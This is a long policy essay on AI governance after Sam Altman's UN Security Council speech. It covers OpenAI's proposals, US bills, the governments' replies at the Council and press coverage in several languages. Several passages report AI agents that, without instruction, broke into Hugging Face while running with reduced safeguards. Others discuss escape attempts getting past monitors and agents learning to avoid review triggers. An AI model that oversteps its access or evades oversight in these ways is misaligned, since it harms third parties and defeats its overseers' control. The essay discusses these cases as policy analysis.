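On 9 September Lehane called for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation and for Congress to act before it adjourned. He went beyond the June blueprint in two ways. He wanted governments to establish shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop, which comes much closer to setting conditions on training. He also wanted developers to notify any organisation whose protected systems their models broke into during development or testing, which would have covered Hugging Face.

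OpenAI had already asked California for such a notification rule. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that OpenAI had opposed, while Lehane lists it among the laws OpenAI "has supported". Constantin's description is closer to the record. In August 2025, while the legislature was still considering the bill, OpenAI urged Governor Gavin Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or European rules as complying with California's. It did not endorse the bill, and it spoke well of the law only after Newsom signed it.

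Lehane also endorsed four more California bills and said that OpenAI had reconsidered some of them because of the recent jump in capabilities. Two directly concern oversight. SB 813 would designate qualified independent assessors, and AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors. SB 1119 covers children's use of companion chatbots. AB 1864 would guard against biological misuse by making companies that sell synthetic DNA follow federal screening standards. Two weeks after OpenAI endorsed that bill, Altman did not include misuse in his list of dangers.

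| Power | Altman's speech | June blueprint | September paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be informed | Yes | Yes, but incident reports cover deployed models | Yes, and adds break-ins during development and testing |
| To test | Common methods, no tester named | Yes, by CAISI before release | Yes, under the June plan |
| To set conditions | Yes, if governments adopt the standards | Partly; CAISI only recommends | Yes, through shared safety bars |
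| To block | Not requested | Ruled out for releases | Bars for stopping, with no enforcer named |

### From licences to recommendations

On 16 May 2023, Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. The next month he said that control of large models should eventually be democratised and that people should not simply trust him, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. In February 2026 he proposed an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the June blueprint ruled out a domestic veto. In July he suggested a US-led forum that could "serve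 as a governance mechanism over the labs", SiliconANGLE reports, and in November he and Brockman asked for limits on superintelligence that would have little effect without an enforcer. He seems to have moved away from licensing as OpenAI grew, then partly back after the incidents of summer 2026, though he has been more willing to support international controls than domestic ones.

### The bills in Congress

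Congress had passed none of this by early December. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals under consideration on 4 December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

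- **FRONTIER Act.** Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, much like the licensing Altman proposed in 2023.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft, which has one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally cause to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

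OpenAI does not appear to have taken a public position on any of the three in its current form. In September, one of its top executives endorsed an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, a measure requiring independent reviews of AI models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, described OpenAI that month as the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee.

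OpenAI may support audits without supporting these three bills, which contradict its June blueprint on two important points. They would let the government block models, and they would leave stronger state laws in force. Lehane wrote that OpenAI expected to support legislation that materially raised safety standards, even if the company would have designed it differently. If OpenAI endorsed any of the three bills without asking for changes on those two points, that would be good evidence that its position had changed.

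Even the strongest draft, the SAFE AI Act, would take effect too slowly, because most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If METR's trend continued, time horizons would double five times in that period, from 27 hours to about 860, or around five months of full-time work for a skilled person. By the time the regulator started work, models would be quite different from those Congress had in mind.

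### An elected government that wants to go faster

President Trump opposes global regulation of AI. "I'm not going to stifle growth," he told the General Assembly, according to ABC News. If democratic oversight means doing what the elected president wants, it points towards faster development in the country where it matters most.

This does not oblige OpenAI to speed up. When a government declines to restrict a company, the company can still choose to be more careful than the law requires. A president does not speak for the whole of a democracy either. The members of Congress behind the three bills also won elections, and voters who chose a president mainly for his views on prices or immigration did not necessarily approve his policy on superintelligence by doing so.

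Altman told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable and that accountable governments must shape the most important decisions. These principles could conflict, because an elected government might accept a 1% risk of catastrophe for the sake of growth or a lead over China. Altman did not say which principle should prevail in that case.

One reasonable answer is to treat human control of AI as many constitutions treat free elections, as something a temporary majority may not give away, because people who had lost control of AI could no longer vote to correct the mistake. But somebody has to decide when a risk is serious enough to count as giving up control, and if OpenAI decides, a company in San Francisco again holds the power.

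### People with no vote over OpenAI

About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States and have no vote for the government with the most authority over OpenAI, although an AI disaster would not be confined to that country. At a UN meeting in Geneva in July, Secretary-General António Guterres said that societies were undergoing an experiment "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). Better US oversight would provide a plan, but only Americans would have consented to it.

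Foreign governments have some leverage because they can set conditions for selling AI in their own countries. The European Union, with about 450 million people, can restrict or fine companies that want its customers, but a small, poor country can threaten very little. Even the EU has far more influence over sales in Europe than over a training run in Texas, and Altman placed the danger in training.

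Altman's plan for common standards would let each government write the rules into its own law, which respects national choice but gives outsiders no say in what OpenAI builds. His July forum would make the technology available to countries that took part and followed its rules. Because the United States would lead it, other countries might see one nation using the strongest AI to set terms for everyone else. China's ambassador warned the Council of "digital hegemony". A fairer version would give countries with little AI industry a real vote on the rules, though American companies and politicians would probably resist that.

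### A Council that includes autocracies

Altman called for democratic decisions at the Security Council, where two of the veto holders, China and Russia, are not democracies. India, the world's largest democracy, has no permanent seat. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* points out that the permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945.

In July, Altman had used the word "democratic" differently, casting the AI race as a contest between democracies and authoritarians, according to Stan (2026) in *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*. The June blueprint similarly called for stronger export controls to protect America's advantage in computing power. Before the Council, Altman treated democracy mainly as a way of making decisions and asked rival states to cooperate even if they disliked each other. Keeping one country ahead is hard to reconcile with the rule that no country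 should be able to impose its worldview, unless one trusts that country never to do so.

Democracies and autocracies can cooperate more easily on preventing loss of control of AI than on preventing concentrated power. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties, though neither approved of how the other governed, because both wanted to avoid a nuclear war and each could check on the other. China and Russia also have an interest in keeping control of AI. But a safety treaty with an autocracy would do little for the people living under it, because their rulers could keep a powerful model under control and use it to make dissent impossible.

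### The warning as a business strategy

OpenAI is one of the companies most likely to concentrate power in the way Altman described, so it is fair to ask what it gains from the warning. Rules can protect leading companies, which can pay for auditors and lawyers more easily than newcomers can. A single federal law that overrides state laws would save OpenAI money. The warning also makes the company look responsible while it carries on much as before. ABC News noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models within about a week of their first calls to pace frontier AI development.

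OpenAI's own governance strengthens the objection. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and in 2023 Altman cited the board's ability to fire him as a reason for confidence. The board fired him that November, but more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, he returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The strongest formal check on Altman failed the first time the board used it, though partly because his own staff wanted him back.

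After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation held about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation appoints the company's directors, and its safety and security committee can halt a release. OpenAI therefore has more internal checks than an ordinary company, but voters don't elect the people who hold these powers, and Altman sits on the board.

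OpenAI's lobbying record is mixed at best. The company raised its federal lobbying spending from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. It worked to soften the EU's AI Act while Altman was publicly asking for regulation, and in 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

Brockman also became a founding backer of Leading the Future, a political group that launched in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments to oppose what it considers excessive AI regulation. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which OpenAI now lists among the laws it has supported. Brockman and his wife gave another $25 million to President Trump's main political fund. These were personal donations, but thezvi was right to say he would judge the blueprint partly by whether the political groups OpenAI supports adopted the same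 position.

Lehane gives the best reply, which is that frontier developers largely write their own safety rules today, so without public rules the same few companies would continue to govern themselves. He argues that a serious public framework "should reduce, not increase, the concentration of power", and he would apply it only to the handful of well-funded laboratories at the frontier, exempting startups and most open models. That answers much of the worry about newcomers, though a startup would take on the full burden just as it became good enough to compete with OpenAI.

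Lehane's reply is sound, and the company's self-interest does not make it wrong. But it works only if the public body can overrule the company. Under the June blueprint, OpenAI would still make the most important decision, because it could release a model the day after CAISI examined it, found it dangerous and advised against release.

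## The international standards he proposed and how governments answered

At the Security Council, Altman asked for standards that many governments would share, whereas OpenAI's June blueprint had concerned the powers of one government. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, a paper dated 21 September, describes how countries could write these standards together, with the United States in the lead. Two days later, the US representative told the Council that his government opposed any new global structure to constrain AI. Britain and France wanted more international control than Altman had asked for, while China and Russia mainly objected to the prospect of Western countries running it.

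### From a forum to a set of standards

Altman's July proposal was stronger because the US-led forum he described could have offered access to the technology as a reward and might have had some authority over companies.

OpenAI wrote that the standards in the September plan would not be "licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and that each government would decide whether and how to put them into its own law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). This makes the plan much easier to join, because a government gives up no power over its own companies, but a government could also help write every standard and then adopt none. Bengio, by contrast, asked the Council for licensing of frontier AI, Stanciuc reports.

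CAISI and national industry bodies would run the standard-setting, building on AI safety institutes in ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Several of these institutes have worked together in an international network since November 2024. The list includes neither China nor Russia, no Latin American countries, and only one African country, Kenya.

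OpenAI cited aviation and financial stability as fields where countries share technical standards without giving up national authority. That is true, but both fields also rely on licences. An airliner needs a certificate from a national authority before it can carry passengers, and a bank needs a licence before it can take deposits. The shared standards matter largely because regulators can refuse permission to companies that ignore them. OpenAI wants shared standards for AI without a licensing requirement, although any government that adopted the standards could add one.

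### Common tests of capability and risk

Two institutes can give a model the same test and get very different results, because the score depends on how they run it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a hacking task in one attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − 0.9^*k*.

That comes to 10% for one attempt, 65% for ten and 88% for twenty. Two institutes could therefore measure the same model correctly and still disagree, with the one that allowed a single attempt reporting it as fairly harmless and the one that allowed twenty reporting it as dangerous.

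OpenAI had already suggested part of the remedy in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. It lists what evaluators of frontier models increasingly need to disclose, including the exact system tested, the tools it could use, the methods for drawing out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. With those details, each institute could see why the other's number differed. A common standard could go further and fix the number of attempts.

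The September paper gives special attention to recursive self-improvement. OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI wants standards for measuring progress towards it and how much autonomous research goes on inside an AI company. At present each company chooses which figures to report. OpenAI, for example, reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but nobody can compare that with a figure from Anthropic or Google until all three count the same thing.

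Getting companies to report accurately may be harder than agreeing on a definition. A high score would probably attract regulators, so companies would have a reason to undercount, for instance by classing an agent's work as routine engineering instead of research.

### Safeguards and human oversight

Altman asked for standards on whether safeguards are adequate, but press accounts of his speech include no pass mark or method for setting one. Judging a safeguard is harder than measuring a capability because somebody has to choose that pass mark. A monitor that catches 98% of escape attempts may be good enough for a model that tries once a year and can do little harm, but if the model tries a thousand times, about 20 attempts will get through.

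Countries would also have to decide whether to trust each other's judgements. Aviation regulators usually do, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk. Other countries had relied heavily on American certification of the aircraft, whose flight-control software had a dangerous flaw. After a second fatal crash in March 2019, China grounded it within a day and the European Union a day later, both before the United States. Shared standards had not prevented the mistake, but other countries could limit the damage because each still had the power to ground the plane. The AI standards would not create a similar power.

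OpenAI was more specific about human oversight. It wants standards to identify which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review. This is sensible, because people cannot review everything. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July took about 3,500 actions a day. At five minutes each, checking all of them would have taken about 290 hours of work a day. If a rule had picked out the most suspicious 1%, one person could have checked them in about three hours a day.

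The outcome then depends on whether the rule picks the right 1%. A company that wrote its own triggers could leave out awkward cases to keep the workload low. If every company used the same trigger, agents could learn during training to avoid setting it off. The best arrangement might be a minimum set of triggers common to all companies, plus others that each company keeps secret from its models.

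### Evidence that other countries could check

A foreign institute can buy access to a released model and test it, but it cannot see how many agents a company runs internally, what they work on or which alarms its staff ignored. Because Altman said the danger arises during training, the most important evidence would be the hardest for other countries to obtain.

OpenAI prefers to have third parties check companies against common specifications. It helped found the Appia Foundation, hosted by the Linux Foundation, to turn international standards into practical criteria for these checks. The evidence should be reusable, so that a French regulator could rely on an assessment done in California. The assessor would still need access to the company's internal records, and the regulator would need a reason to trust an assessor whom the company might be paying.

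According to Xinhua, Amodei asked the Council for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier AI capabilities, and for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Governments can agree on such a ban without settling how fast AI should advance, but it would be hard to verify because the same model can help design a vaccine or a pathogen.

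### Newcomers and open models

Altman's condition that standards should suit both open and closed models is hard to meet. The developer of a closed model runs it on its own computers or a partner's, so it can monitor use, block accounts and withdraw the model. Once a developer releases an open model, other people have copies on their own machines, and the developer can't rely on any of those safeguards. A standard that required developers to monitor use would, in effect, exclude open models.

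A fairer standard would limit how much harm a skilled attacker could do with a model as released. Testers would try to get past a closed model's filters and would retrain an open model to remove its refusals. Both would face the same limit, but the open model would be less likely to pass because an attacker has more freedom with it. The standard could therefore be neutrally worded and still burden open developers more, which matters diplomatically because China promotes open models.

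A different problem with the condition about established companies is who writes the standards. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers. A government agency supervises it and approves its rules. Without a similar supervisor, three of the largest AI companies would write rules for their competitors.

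OpenAI had promised to build voluntary industry standards "with or without government support". In its September paper, it asks standard-setters to consult developers of open and closed models, independent experts and academics, and not to favour particular companies, countries or business models. Consultation helps, but a startup that comments on a draft standard has much less influence than a company that writes it.

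### What would happen if a model escaped

The July break-in comes close to being a realistic example. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents were running with reduced safeguards, and nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

Suppose agents at a company in California escape in the same way and break into a business in France through an unknown flaw in software that a Kenyan power company also uses. Under Altman's proposal and the September paper, the incident would be reported roughly as follows. The gaps are details missing from press accounts of both.

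| Step | What the proposal offers | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| The company notices the escape | Standards for incidents in testing as well as in the real world | Whether the clock starts at the first alarm or after staff confirm it |
| It grades the incident | Common severity levels | Who can correct a grade that is too low |
| It tells the US government | Fast and accurate reporting | The deadline, and any penalty for missing it |
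| The US government tells France and Kenya | Secure channels between governments | Whether it must tell them, and how soon |
| The Kenyan company repairs the flaw | Infrastructure operators can use the channels | Who may see the details before a repair exists |
| Other governments respond | Each applies its own law | Whether any of them can have the training stopped |

Covering incidents in testing improves on the June blueprint, which limited incident reports to deployed models. An OpenAI official confirmed the wider scope to Curi (*Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, 2026). Bengio also asked the Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism, so he and Altman largely agreed on incident reporting.

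Severity levels work only if two people given the same facts would choose the same level. Nuclear regulators have used a seven-step scale since 1990, based on things they can measure, such as the amount of radioactive material released. An AI incident is harder to grade early on. In July nobody had been injured, so a company that judged by harm alone could have chosen a low level, while one that judged by how many agents had escaped their controls would have chosen a high one.

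Existing laws differ on how fast developers must report a safety incident. New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Even 72 hours is too slow for an attack that is still going on. At the average pace of the July attack, agents would take about 10,400 actions in that time. In 15 days they would take almost 52,000, three times as many as in the whole attack.

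Other countries worry most that a government will receive a report and not pass it on to them. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union didn't announce the accident until two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Within five months, countries had adopted a convention that requires a state to notify any other state that its nuclear accident might affect. The convention shows that rival governments can agree on early warning quickly after a scare. They need early warning even more with AI, because a foreign victim may mistake an escaped agent for an ordinary hacker and never learn which company it came from.

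Secure channels raise a different problem, because the details that help the Kenyan power company repair the flaw would also help an attacker exploit it. A channel with many recipients would leak, but restricting it to a few would leave many systems exposed. Including China would be especially contentious, because a Chinese regulation in force since 2021 requires technology suppliers to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours. American officials would fear that Chinese hackers could use what came through the channel. If China were left out, its hospitals and power stations would keep the same flaw, and an agent that reached them could spread from there.

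### What governments told the Council

French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot wanted the most ambitious arrangement. He said that AI capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. He urged countries to write rules together within the UN and to set up a global mechanism for governing AI. His principle, if applied, would limit the pace of development, which Altman's standards alone would not do.

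Barrot compared AI with the dawn of the atomic age. He said countries must regulate it, "just as with the atom back then", to gain the benefits and avoid the worst, ABC News reports. The comparison is less encouraging than he made it sound. The United States, now the reluctant power on regulating AI, proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union would not accept the plan, and the two countries built tens of thousands of warheads. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened only in 1957.

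Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, based his argument mainly on the AI companies' own warnings. He said the companies were telling governments in stark terms that "it cannot be left to them" to prevent disaster, and added, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He wanted governments to ensure that AI was safe, make AI companies more transparent and get better at preventing accidents. He argued that people would gain AI's full benefits only once regulation was in place. He also proposed seeking a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

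China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for international cooperation that gave equal weight to development and security, but much of what he said was about access to AI. He said every country should be free to choose its own AI technology, and warned against "banding together into a petty us-vs.-them clique". He wanted countries to promote open-source models, which Chinese developers favour.

Fu did not name OpenAI's plan, but his warning fits it closely, because a US-led group of ten institutes without China would look like a clique to Beijing. Fu and Altman agreed that the rules should leave room for open models. China also has a commercial interest in this, since its open models compete with the closed ones that OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

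Alexander Repkin, a deputy permanent representative to the UN, delivered the Russian statement. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI published the fullest account, *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026). Repkin objected to the venue as well as the content. He argued that Western countries dominate the Security Council and would try to impose a self-serving approach on everyone else, while Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats to be heard properly. He also complained that Western governments hold closed summits on military AI without inviting most developing countries.

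Repkin wanted specialised bodies to handle these issues, with a new UN mechanism on information security covering AI-assisted cyberattacks and a group of government experts in Geneva covering military uses. He said the Geneva group had agreed a report by consensus in early September, with a working definition of lethal autonomous weapons and ways of keeping them under human control. He also thought it counterproductive for France to present AI purely as a source of risk.

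His argument about specialists has some merit, because the Council has no technical staff. But neither of his venues fits the July break-in well. The agents were not weapons, and UN talks on information security have dealt mainly with what states do to each other, whereas these agents belonged to a company whose staff had not ordered the attack.

Repkin gave a more detailed list of controls than press accounts attribute to Altman. He mentioned making systems more reliable, restricting the types of target, limiting where and how long a system operates, and being able to intervene and switch it off. But he insisted that each state should choose its own form of control. Russia's use of drones in Ukraine makes that position hard to accept on trust. If Toyama's account of the August drone strike is correct, a Russian system had recently chosen its own human targets.

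### A leader that did not want the job

Michael Kratsios, who spoke for the United States, had already rejected global governance of AI at the Council's debate in September 2025. He said then that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. OpenAI therefore knew the US position when it proposed American leadership a year later.

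That probably explains why it proposed technical standards that CAISI coordinates and each country adopts by choice. Because these standards need no new UN agency and take no decisions away from Washington, they are not global governance in any strong sense. Kratsios could accept everything in the September paper without contradicting what he told the Council, and American companies might welcome standards that made it easier to sell abroad.

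But to lead, the United States would have to do more than not object. It would have to give CAISI money and staff, and let its officials share test results with foreign governments. Above all, the White House would have to accept that other countries could sometimes outvote it or prove it wrong. A government intent on keeping its lead over China may well use standards to help its own companies, though OpenAI said standards should not be used that way.

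OpenAI could have asked Britain, Japan or the institutes as a group to lead. They would have been more enthusiastic, but they would have had less influence because they could not compel an American company to hand over internal records. Choosing the United States therefore makes sense, but the plan then depends on the government least interested in it. The ten institutes could still agree on common tests without the United States and apply them to released models, but they would have much more trouble applying them to training in California or Texas.

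### What had followed by December

Talks between the United States and China offered the most direct chance of a rule between rivals. On the weekend before the speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to pose a national security risk. Curi described this as a discussion, not an agreement, and added that industry recommendations would heavily inform the American approach.

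Such a channel would fill one of the largest gaps in OpenAI's plan, since China is outside the network of institutes. A good precedent is the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. That threshold was much clearer than "national security risk", and a government embarrassed by an incident could decide that it fell just short of the vaguer one. A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call from the American defence secretary to his Chinese counterpart.

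On 24 November, Euronews' *Гутерриш призвал страны за год создать глобальные гарантии безопасности ИИ* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General Guterres wanted countries to create global AI safety safeguards within a year. RAPSI's *Генсек ООН призвал к обсуждению глобальной системы обеспечения безопасности ИИ* (2026) describes a more modest request, for member states to start discussing a multilateral framework for managing the risks. A year is a short time for either, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would have to hold governments to the deadline.

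Russia got a text through a UN committee first. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions, adopted a Russian draft resolution on AI governance, according to *Зампостпреда при ООН*, published in the newspaper Kommersant on 25 November 2026. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Its 13 points include respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system, but the draft leaves out military uses. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

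The vote was 79 in favour and 57 against, with 42 abstentions, so only 44% of participating countries supported it. Repkin had told the Council in September that dialogue on AI must rest on consensus, but two months later Russia won a vote that divided the UN. Dmitry Chumakov, another Russian deputy representative, said that Western states had tried to block the text and that its supporters wanted a digital future free of "diktat" by certain countries and corporations. The resolution will not be binding even if the full Assembly passes it, and Kommersant's account does not suggest that it would create the tests or incident reports Altman requested.

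The September standards would also be useful for the limits on superintelligence that OpenAI proposed on 30 November, because countries cannot enforce a limit until they agree on how to measure what it restricts.

Britain's G20 presidency offers the best opportunity to bring the governments together. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia, France, India, Brazil and South Africa, so it avoids some of Fu's and Repkin's complaints about Western clubs. But it cannot bind its members and normally works by consensus, so Miliband will need American consent for his single set of standards. He may get it more easily if he starts with incident reporting, which the United States has already discussed with China.

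## How Russian, Spanish-language and US outlets reported the speech

Most people who heard about Altman's speech got a few sentences that a reporter had picked out and, outside the English-speaking world, translated. Russian, Spanish-language and US outlets all carried his warning about losing control of AI, but they mostly left out his call for democratic decisions and his promise to slow down.

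### Where the reports came from

Nine articles from 23 to 25 September are detailed enough to compare closely, and four of them are Russian. The state news agency RIA Novosti filed a short dispatch from the UN about concentrated power and, four minutes later, a second about the speed of AI. Life.ru, a news site that discloses funding from Russia's digital ministry, published *Глава OpenAI предупредил о риске потери контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026). The longest Russian account is Antipov's *OpenAI и Anthropic создают всё более мощный ИИ и теперь просят ООН* (2026), written for the cybersecurity site SecurityLab.

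Both of the fuller Spanish-language reports reprint agency copy. *Sam Altman advierte en la ONU del peligro de la IA* (Cofán Mazás, 2026), published by the regional Spanish news site La Voz de Asturias, is a dispatch from the Spanish agency EFE. *En la ONU, Altman de OpenAI pide 'extremo cuidado' con la IA* (Aristegui Noticias, 2026) reprints a text by the French agency AFP for Mexican readers.

In the United States, ABC News published its own report and also carried the Associated Press story by Borenstein and Peltz. The ninth article, which Stanciuc wrote for the European English-language outlet The Next Web, mentioned the pledge in its headline.

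Life.ru does not name its source, but it quotes a sentence about "extreme caution" that neither RIA dispatch contains, so it did more than rewrite RIA. Antipov's report, the fullest Russian account, drew partly on an American one. It links to OpenAI's page of Altman's remarks and to the AP story on the website of the Beaumont Enterprise, a Texas newspaper.

Searches in Russian found no report of the speech by TASS, RBC or Kommersant, and a single search in Spanish found none by El País, Infobae or Europa Press. Any of these outlets may have published one. The US group leaves out Axios and the large national newspapers, and the comparison covers only headlines and summaries for several smaller outlets. This sample can show what readers of a particular article learned, but not how a country's press as a whole treated the speech or why an editor chose a headline.

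| Outlet | Published (New York time) | Headline, translated or shortened | Words of Altman's it quoted | Elements present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIA Novosti, first dispatch | 23 Sept., 15:40 | OpenAI head warns at UN of concentration of power | "excessive concentration of power" | Lost control |
| RIA Novosti, second dispatch | 23 Sept., 15:44 | AI may develop faster than people can react | "faster than our institutions" | Lost control |
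| Associated Press | 23 Sept., 15:53, later updated | For the sake of humanity, please control the AI technology we created | "We could lose control of the future to AI" | Lost control, US refusal |
| Aristegui Noticias (AFP) | 23 Sept., 16:01 | At UN, OpenAI's Altman asks for "extreme care" with AI | "requires extreme care" | Lost control, in AFP's own words |
| Stanciuc, The Next Web | 23 Sept., 16:02 | Altman tells Security Council OpenAI will slow down | "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past" | Lost control, democratic oversight, pledge |
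| Cofán Mazás (EFE) | 23 Sept., 16:26 | Altman warns of AI's danger and demands democratic oversight | "by and for the people" | Lost control; democratic oversight in the headline only |
| ABC News | 23 Sept., 18:43 | OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs call for global cooperation | "this moment calls for extreme care" | All four |
| Life.ru | 23 Sept., 19:20 | OpenAI head warns of risk of losing control over AI | "This moment requires extreme caution" | Lost control |
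| Antipov, SecurityLab | 25 Sept., 06:25 | OpenAI and Anthropic build ever stronger AI and now ask UN to restrain it | None | Lost control, US refusal |

"Extreme care" was the phrase that outlets reported most consistently. ABC News, EFE, AFP and Life.ru all used nearly the same form, so it is one of the best-attested phrases in the speech.

### How timing shaped the reports

Several early reports could not have included the US reply at the Council. The EFE text that Cofán Mazás ran uses the future tense for Amodei and Delangue, so EFE wrote it before either had spoken. The Council's members replied only after the guests. RIA's two dispatches are earlier still. The Associated Press story first appeared at 15:53, but it could quote Kratsios because ABC News was still updating its copy at 01:20 the next morning.

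President Trump had rejected global regulation of AI the day before, so every outlet could have mentioned that. ABC News put Trump's words directly under its headline. Life.ru, which published more than three and a half hours after RIA, reported his plan for a new "AI Force" but left out his rejection of global regulation.

RIA's reporter had almost certainly heard Altman's pledge to slow down before filing the first dispatch, so timing does not explain why RIA left it out either. The dispatch quotes his condition for training models, which in Stanciuc's account comes just after the pledge. The line about labs in San Francisco came later in the speech, possibly too late for a dispatch filed at 15:40.

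### Russian reports of Altman and of Russia

RIA split the speech into two dispatches, giving each of Altman's dangers its own headline. The first dispatch covers both dangers but leads with concentrated power, which Altman had put second. The second dispatch does not mention his concern about concentrated power.

The first dispatch also makes two errors. It places Altman "on the sidelines" of the General Assembly, although RIA's second dispatch correctly names the Security Council. Its photo caption calls him the *former* chief executive of OpenAI, probably because the caption dates from November 2023, when the board had briefly fired him. Infox.ru's *На генассамблее ООН заявили об угрозе ИИ для всего человечества* (2026) also moved the warning to the General Assembly, and Espinoza's *Creadores de ChatGPT y Claude advierten en la ONU* (2026), in the Ecuadorian newspaper Expreso, called the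 venue the UN "assembly". The mistake matters a little because generally only the Council can bind states.

Antipov's headline is the most pointed in the Russian group because it contrasts what the companies build with what they ask for. His article is more even-handed, noting that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to stop AI development altogether and that their proposals are company positions, not UN decisions. He ends by asking who will have the right to measure the risk, check that companies obey the limits and slow development if necessary. This question comes closer to Altman's point about democratic decisions than anything else in the group, though Antipov does not mention democracy.

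None of the four Russian articles reports what Russia's representative told the Council. Antipov describes the American and British positions but not the Russian or Chinese ones. RAPSI, by contrast, gives a long account of Repkin's statement but never mentions Altman. A Russian reader would have needed at least two articles to learn that the speech and the Russian objections came from the same meeting.

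Two months later, a Kommersant headline cited a Russian diplomat as saying that Russia had "secured" the adoption of its resolution, although the story makes clear that only a committee had voted. American readers heard little about Russia's position either. The first twenty paragraphs of the Associated Press story quote speakers from Britain, the United States, China, France, Liberia and Ukraine, but not Repkin.

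### Spanish-language headlines

EFE's dispatch has the longest quotation of Altman's appeal for cooperation between rival countries, ending with his hope that this would be "one of those moments" when they come together. EFE added that he had not referred directly to China. The AFP text is much shorter and focuses on the balance Altman wanted between "blind optimism" and doom.

Spanish-language outlets mostly put the danger first. The Argentine newspaper Página 12 stayed closest to the English with *Sam Altman: "Podríamos perder el control del futuro frente a la Inteligencia Artificial"* (2026). Luis A. (2026), in *OpenAI y Anthropic advierten ante la ONU* on the technology site Teknófilo, and Espinoza both said, in almost the same words, that AI could escape human control.

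Many outlets treated Altman and Amodei as a pair, which makes it hard to tell who said what. La Nación's *Los líderes tecnológicos llevaron la alarma por la inteligencia artificial* (2026) has "Risk to humanity" in its headline, probably from Amodei, who told the Council that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Espinoza attributes one quotation, that no nation can manage this alone, to both men. A reader could easily think that OpenAI and Anthropic had made a joint speech, although the two men's lists of dangers differed.

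Spanish-speaking readers learned of the US refusal more from summaries than from news agency reports. La Nación reported that Trump had rejected a global regulatory scheme, and Luis A. said that the United States opposed it.

### What US outlets put first

The Associated Press opened with company heads who "pleaded with the United Nations" to save the world by regulating what they were designing, then quoted one sentence each from Amodei and Altman. This opening vividly conveys how odd the scene was, and both quotations are genuine. But AP also wrote that both men wanted countries to set safeguards through the Security Council, which probably overstates the Council's role in a plan that left lawmaking to each government.

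AP's story also ran under a much plainer headline, in which the heads of AI firms simply tell the Security Council something. The same reporting can therefore look like a plea or a routine briefing, depending on the website.

ABC News focused on the disagreement with Trump and gave Altman's speech more space, including his requests for standards, incident reporting and secure channels. It also slightly blurred the difference between the two executives' warnings. ABC wrote that the tech leaders had warned about AI "getting into the wrong hands", which fits Amodei's fear of misuse better than Altman's fear of concentrated power.

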